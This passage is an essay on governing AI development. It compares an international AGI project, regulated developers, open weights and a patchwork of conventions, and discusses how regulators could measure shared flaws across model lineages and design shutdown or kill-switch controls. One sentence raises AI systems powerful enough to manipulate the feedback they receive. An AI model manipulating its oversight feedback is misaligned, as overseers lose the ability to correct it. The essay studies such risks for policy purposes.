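The plan protects more against a government failing than against a flaw in the AI. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that if AI progress became fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government. If one of the nine member governments then became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, but all nine could be overseeing the same flawed model.

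The project could hire several companies to build different kinds of systems, since the plan allows more than one contractor. But splitting its computing power among them would use up some of its lead. Forethought suggests training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be, so that the project can afford to slow down at dangerous moments. If a project with three times the usual computing power divided it equally among three systems, none would be larger than usual. The members would also set common limits on the values of every system, partly to keep any system from being loyal to a single country. If the members overlooked something important, all the systems could have the same gap.

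The author tentatively favoured an international project but has since become more hesitant, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment.

### Several developers under common rules

A government could instead leave several developers in place and regulate them. In the discussion, a Forethought author suggested compute thresholds, compulsory evaluations, transparency and security standards, and perhaps licences above a certain level of risk. A critic objected that rules strict enough to decide who can train which models already amount to centralisation. Forethought uses "centralisation" only for a world in which a single project does all the pre-training.

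A regulator with the power to halt five AI developers doesn't have to tell them what data or algorithms to use. It could stop a dangerous lineage without making the others more alike, if it noticed the danger in time and the developer still controlled the weights.

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, proposes a related arrangement for defensive AI. Several democracies would fund non-profit laboratories that no single government controls, and an umbrella organisation would coordinate them and set safety standards. If one laboratory lost control of a system, the others would have systems of similar ability to resist it.

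Bengio wants all laboratories to share their progress so that none gets far ahead. This helps with defence, because a system months behind may be unable to resist an attack. But laboratories that share training methods can also share the flaws those methods produce. They could limit this by exchanging test results and warnings while keeping their data and training methods separate, though some would then probably fall behind.

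Common tests have a similar drawback. If developers keep adjusting their models until they pass the same test, any flaws the test misses may remain in all of them. The regulator could keep some tests secret and have different evaluators examine each model, though this would cost more.

The rules would also have to work across borders. Bengio (2024), in *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, wrote that there was then no reliable way to verify compliance with an AI treaty. He thought controls built into chips might provide one, since only a few companies can supply the necessary hardware.

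### Open weights

If developers release their models' weights, thousands of people can adapt the models in ways no company would have considered, and outsiders can look for flaws without asking permission. Bengio warned in 2023 that licensing and limits on open release could give a few laboratories too much power, a problem that open release avoids.

Releasing a model openly does little for independence by itself, because all its versions descend from the same original. Granite's 146 descendants could differ in many ways and still share a flaw inherited from it. Several unrelated open models would be more independent, but anyone could merge them or distil one into another.

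Open release also makes a dangerous lineage hardest to stop. A government could order cloud companies not to run a model, but it couldn't delete every private copy. Open release therefore rules out the complete control over AI reproduction that some biologists call for. The danger depends on what the model can do, so open release may be reasonable for weaker models and reckless for one that could help design a pandemic virus. Developers could reduce the risk by running a model on their own servers for a year before releasing it, to learn what people use it for.

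### A patchwork held together by conventions

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing...*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that everyone would eventually agree on one set of values given enough time and information. In their view, societies hold together because people with different values follow common conventions. For example, members of rival parties can pass laws together because they follow the same rules of debate and voting.

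They therefore want many AI systems that each suit a particular setting. A mildly offensive joke might be fine from an assistant for comedy writers but not from one that provides technical support to a company. A single system for everyone has to be bland enough for the least tolerant setting. They propose four principles:

- Context. Systems know more about where they are and whom they are dealing with.
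- Community choice. Each community shapes the norms of the systems it uses, within limits that the wider society sets.
- Continual adaptation. Systems keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Divided authority. Users, developers, platforms and regulators each make some of the decisions.

One objection is that conventions need enforcement, which Leibo and colleagues largely accept. They note that some people obey rules only because the state forces them to, as when the US government enforced the desegregation of schools. They also describe a free-rider problem, in which a developer skips expensive safety work but still benefits from others' caution. They propose monitoring powerful actors, punishing violations and preventing anyone from becoming dominant.

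That could work for offences that people can survive and punish. If an AI company's assistant insults its users, they can complain or leave, and the company has a reason to change it. Punishment is no use after an irreversible disaster. Leibo and colleagues also consider AI systems powerful enough to manipulate the feedback they receive. They say the feedback mechanisms should become stronger when someone tries to manipulate them, but they don't give a design that would achieve this.

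The patchwork doesn't guarantee that systems will fail independently either. Leibo and colleagues allow all the systems to branch from one base model, whose provider would maintain the basic safety limits. A thousand communities could then have systems with very different manners and the same hidden flaw. The proposal is better suited to preventing conflict over whose values AI should follow.

### What a regulator would have to measure

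To find out whether lineages are independent, a regulator would need to test many models together. Kim and colleagues have shown that researchers can compare hundreds of models for shared errors, and Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues have a measure of how few attacks it takes to defeat a whole group of models. The regulator would probably learn more from shared dangerous failures, such as helping with the same weapon, than from shared exam mistakes.

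As *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* shows, a regulator's measurement of how independent AI systems are would depend on the models, questions and baseline it chose. The regulator should publish those choices before measuring, or companies will argue for whichever comparison makes them look independent.

The cause of the correlation matters too. Ross and colleagues divide the variation in trading decisions that the price gap doesn't explain into three parts. A share $a$ is common to models of the same family, a share $p$ is common to all models because of their circumstances, and the rest is individual. For a large population divided equally among $K$ families, their equations imply an average correlation of

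$$p+\frac{a}{K}$$

If $a$ is 0.3 and $p$ is 0.2, the correlation is 0.5 with one family and 0.26 with five. More families can't bring it below 0.2. In the simulated market, $p$ came mainly from giving all the traders the same starting portfolio, so that they ran out of cash at similar times. A regulator could reduce that sort of correlation by varying the traders' circumstances, but adding AI companies wouldn't help. The formula assumes that families share only their circumstances, which is too optimistic if they learned from the same text.

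The regulator would therefore need to know where each model's training data came from, including any outputs from other models. Ross and colleagues mention compulsory disclosure of a model's origins as one possible remedy. Knowing which company built each model is not enough, because two companies may have distilled their models from the same teacher model.

The regulator would also need to know how many critical services depend on each model lineage. Suppose three suppliers each serve a third of a country's hospitals. If all three use the same base model, every hospital depends on the same lineage, although no supplier has more than a third of the market. The regulator would have to trace each service back to its base model.

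There is little sign that any regulator was measuring this in 2026, though some agencies may be doing related work that they haven't published. Ross and colleagues wrote in September that no existing audit would detect a model that did well in every individual test but added greatly to the common risk. They call for audits of whole populations of models, much as financial regulators monitor risks across many banks. They also cite a December 2025 report in which scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors the EU's financial system, raised the concern that firms using similar models may behave alike and become harder to supervise.

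A regulator can measure how similar AI systems are without forbidding similarity. Hedden and Raghavan find the objections to monoculture weaker than critics suppose, and many shared errors do little harm. Requiring models from different lineages would make more sense for power grids than for film recommendations. Regulators may have to compel some of this diversity in power grids, since operators left to themselves would probably choose much the same model.

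### When independence and control conflict

Diversity and common oversight conflict when oversight gives every lineage something in common. A compulsory safety method could make each system safer but leave them all with the same weakness. A kill switch that works on every lineage is useful if they are all dangerous, but an attacker who gained control of it could disable the safe systems too. Separate switches for each lineage would prevent this, but shutting everything down in an emergency would take longer.

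One agency can have the legal authority to order shutdowns at several companies whose models have nothing in common. It can also inspect their data centres and security without asking them to train their models in the same way.

Neither demand helps with harm that spreads faster than anyone can react. If a model has already given a terrorist group the design of a virus, the group will still have it after the model is switched off. Inspectors have to find flaws like this before release, and they can spend more time on each lineage if there are fewer of them.

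For slower dangers, having several lineages can make it easier to stop one. If every hospital in a country relies on one model, a health minister who suspects a flaw must either leave it on or disrupt care everywhere. The minister might wait for proof, and by then it could be too late. If each hospital can switch to an unrelated model, a false alarm disrupts care much less, so the minister can act on weaker evidence. The hospitals would have to practise switching, for instance by running on the second model one day a month.
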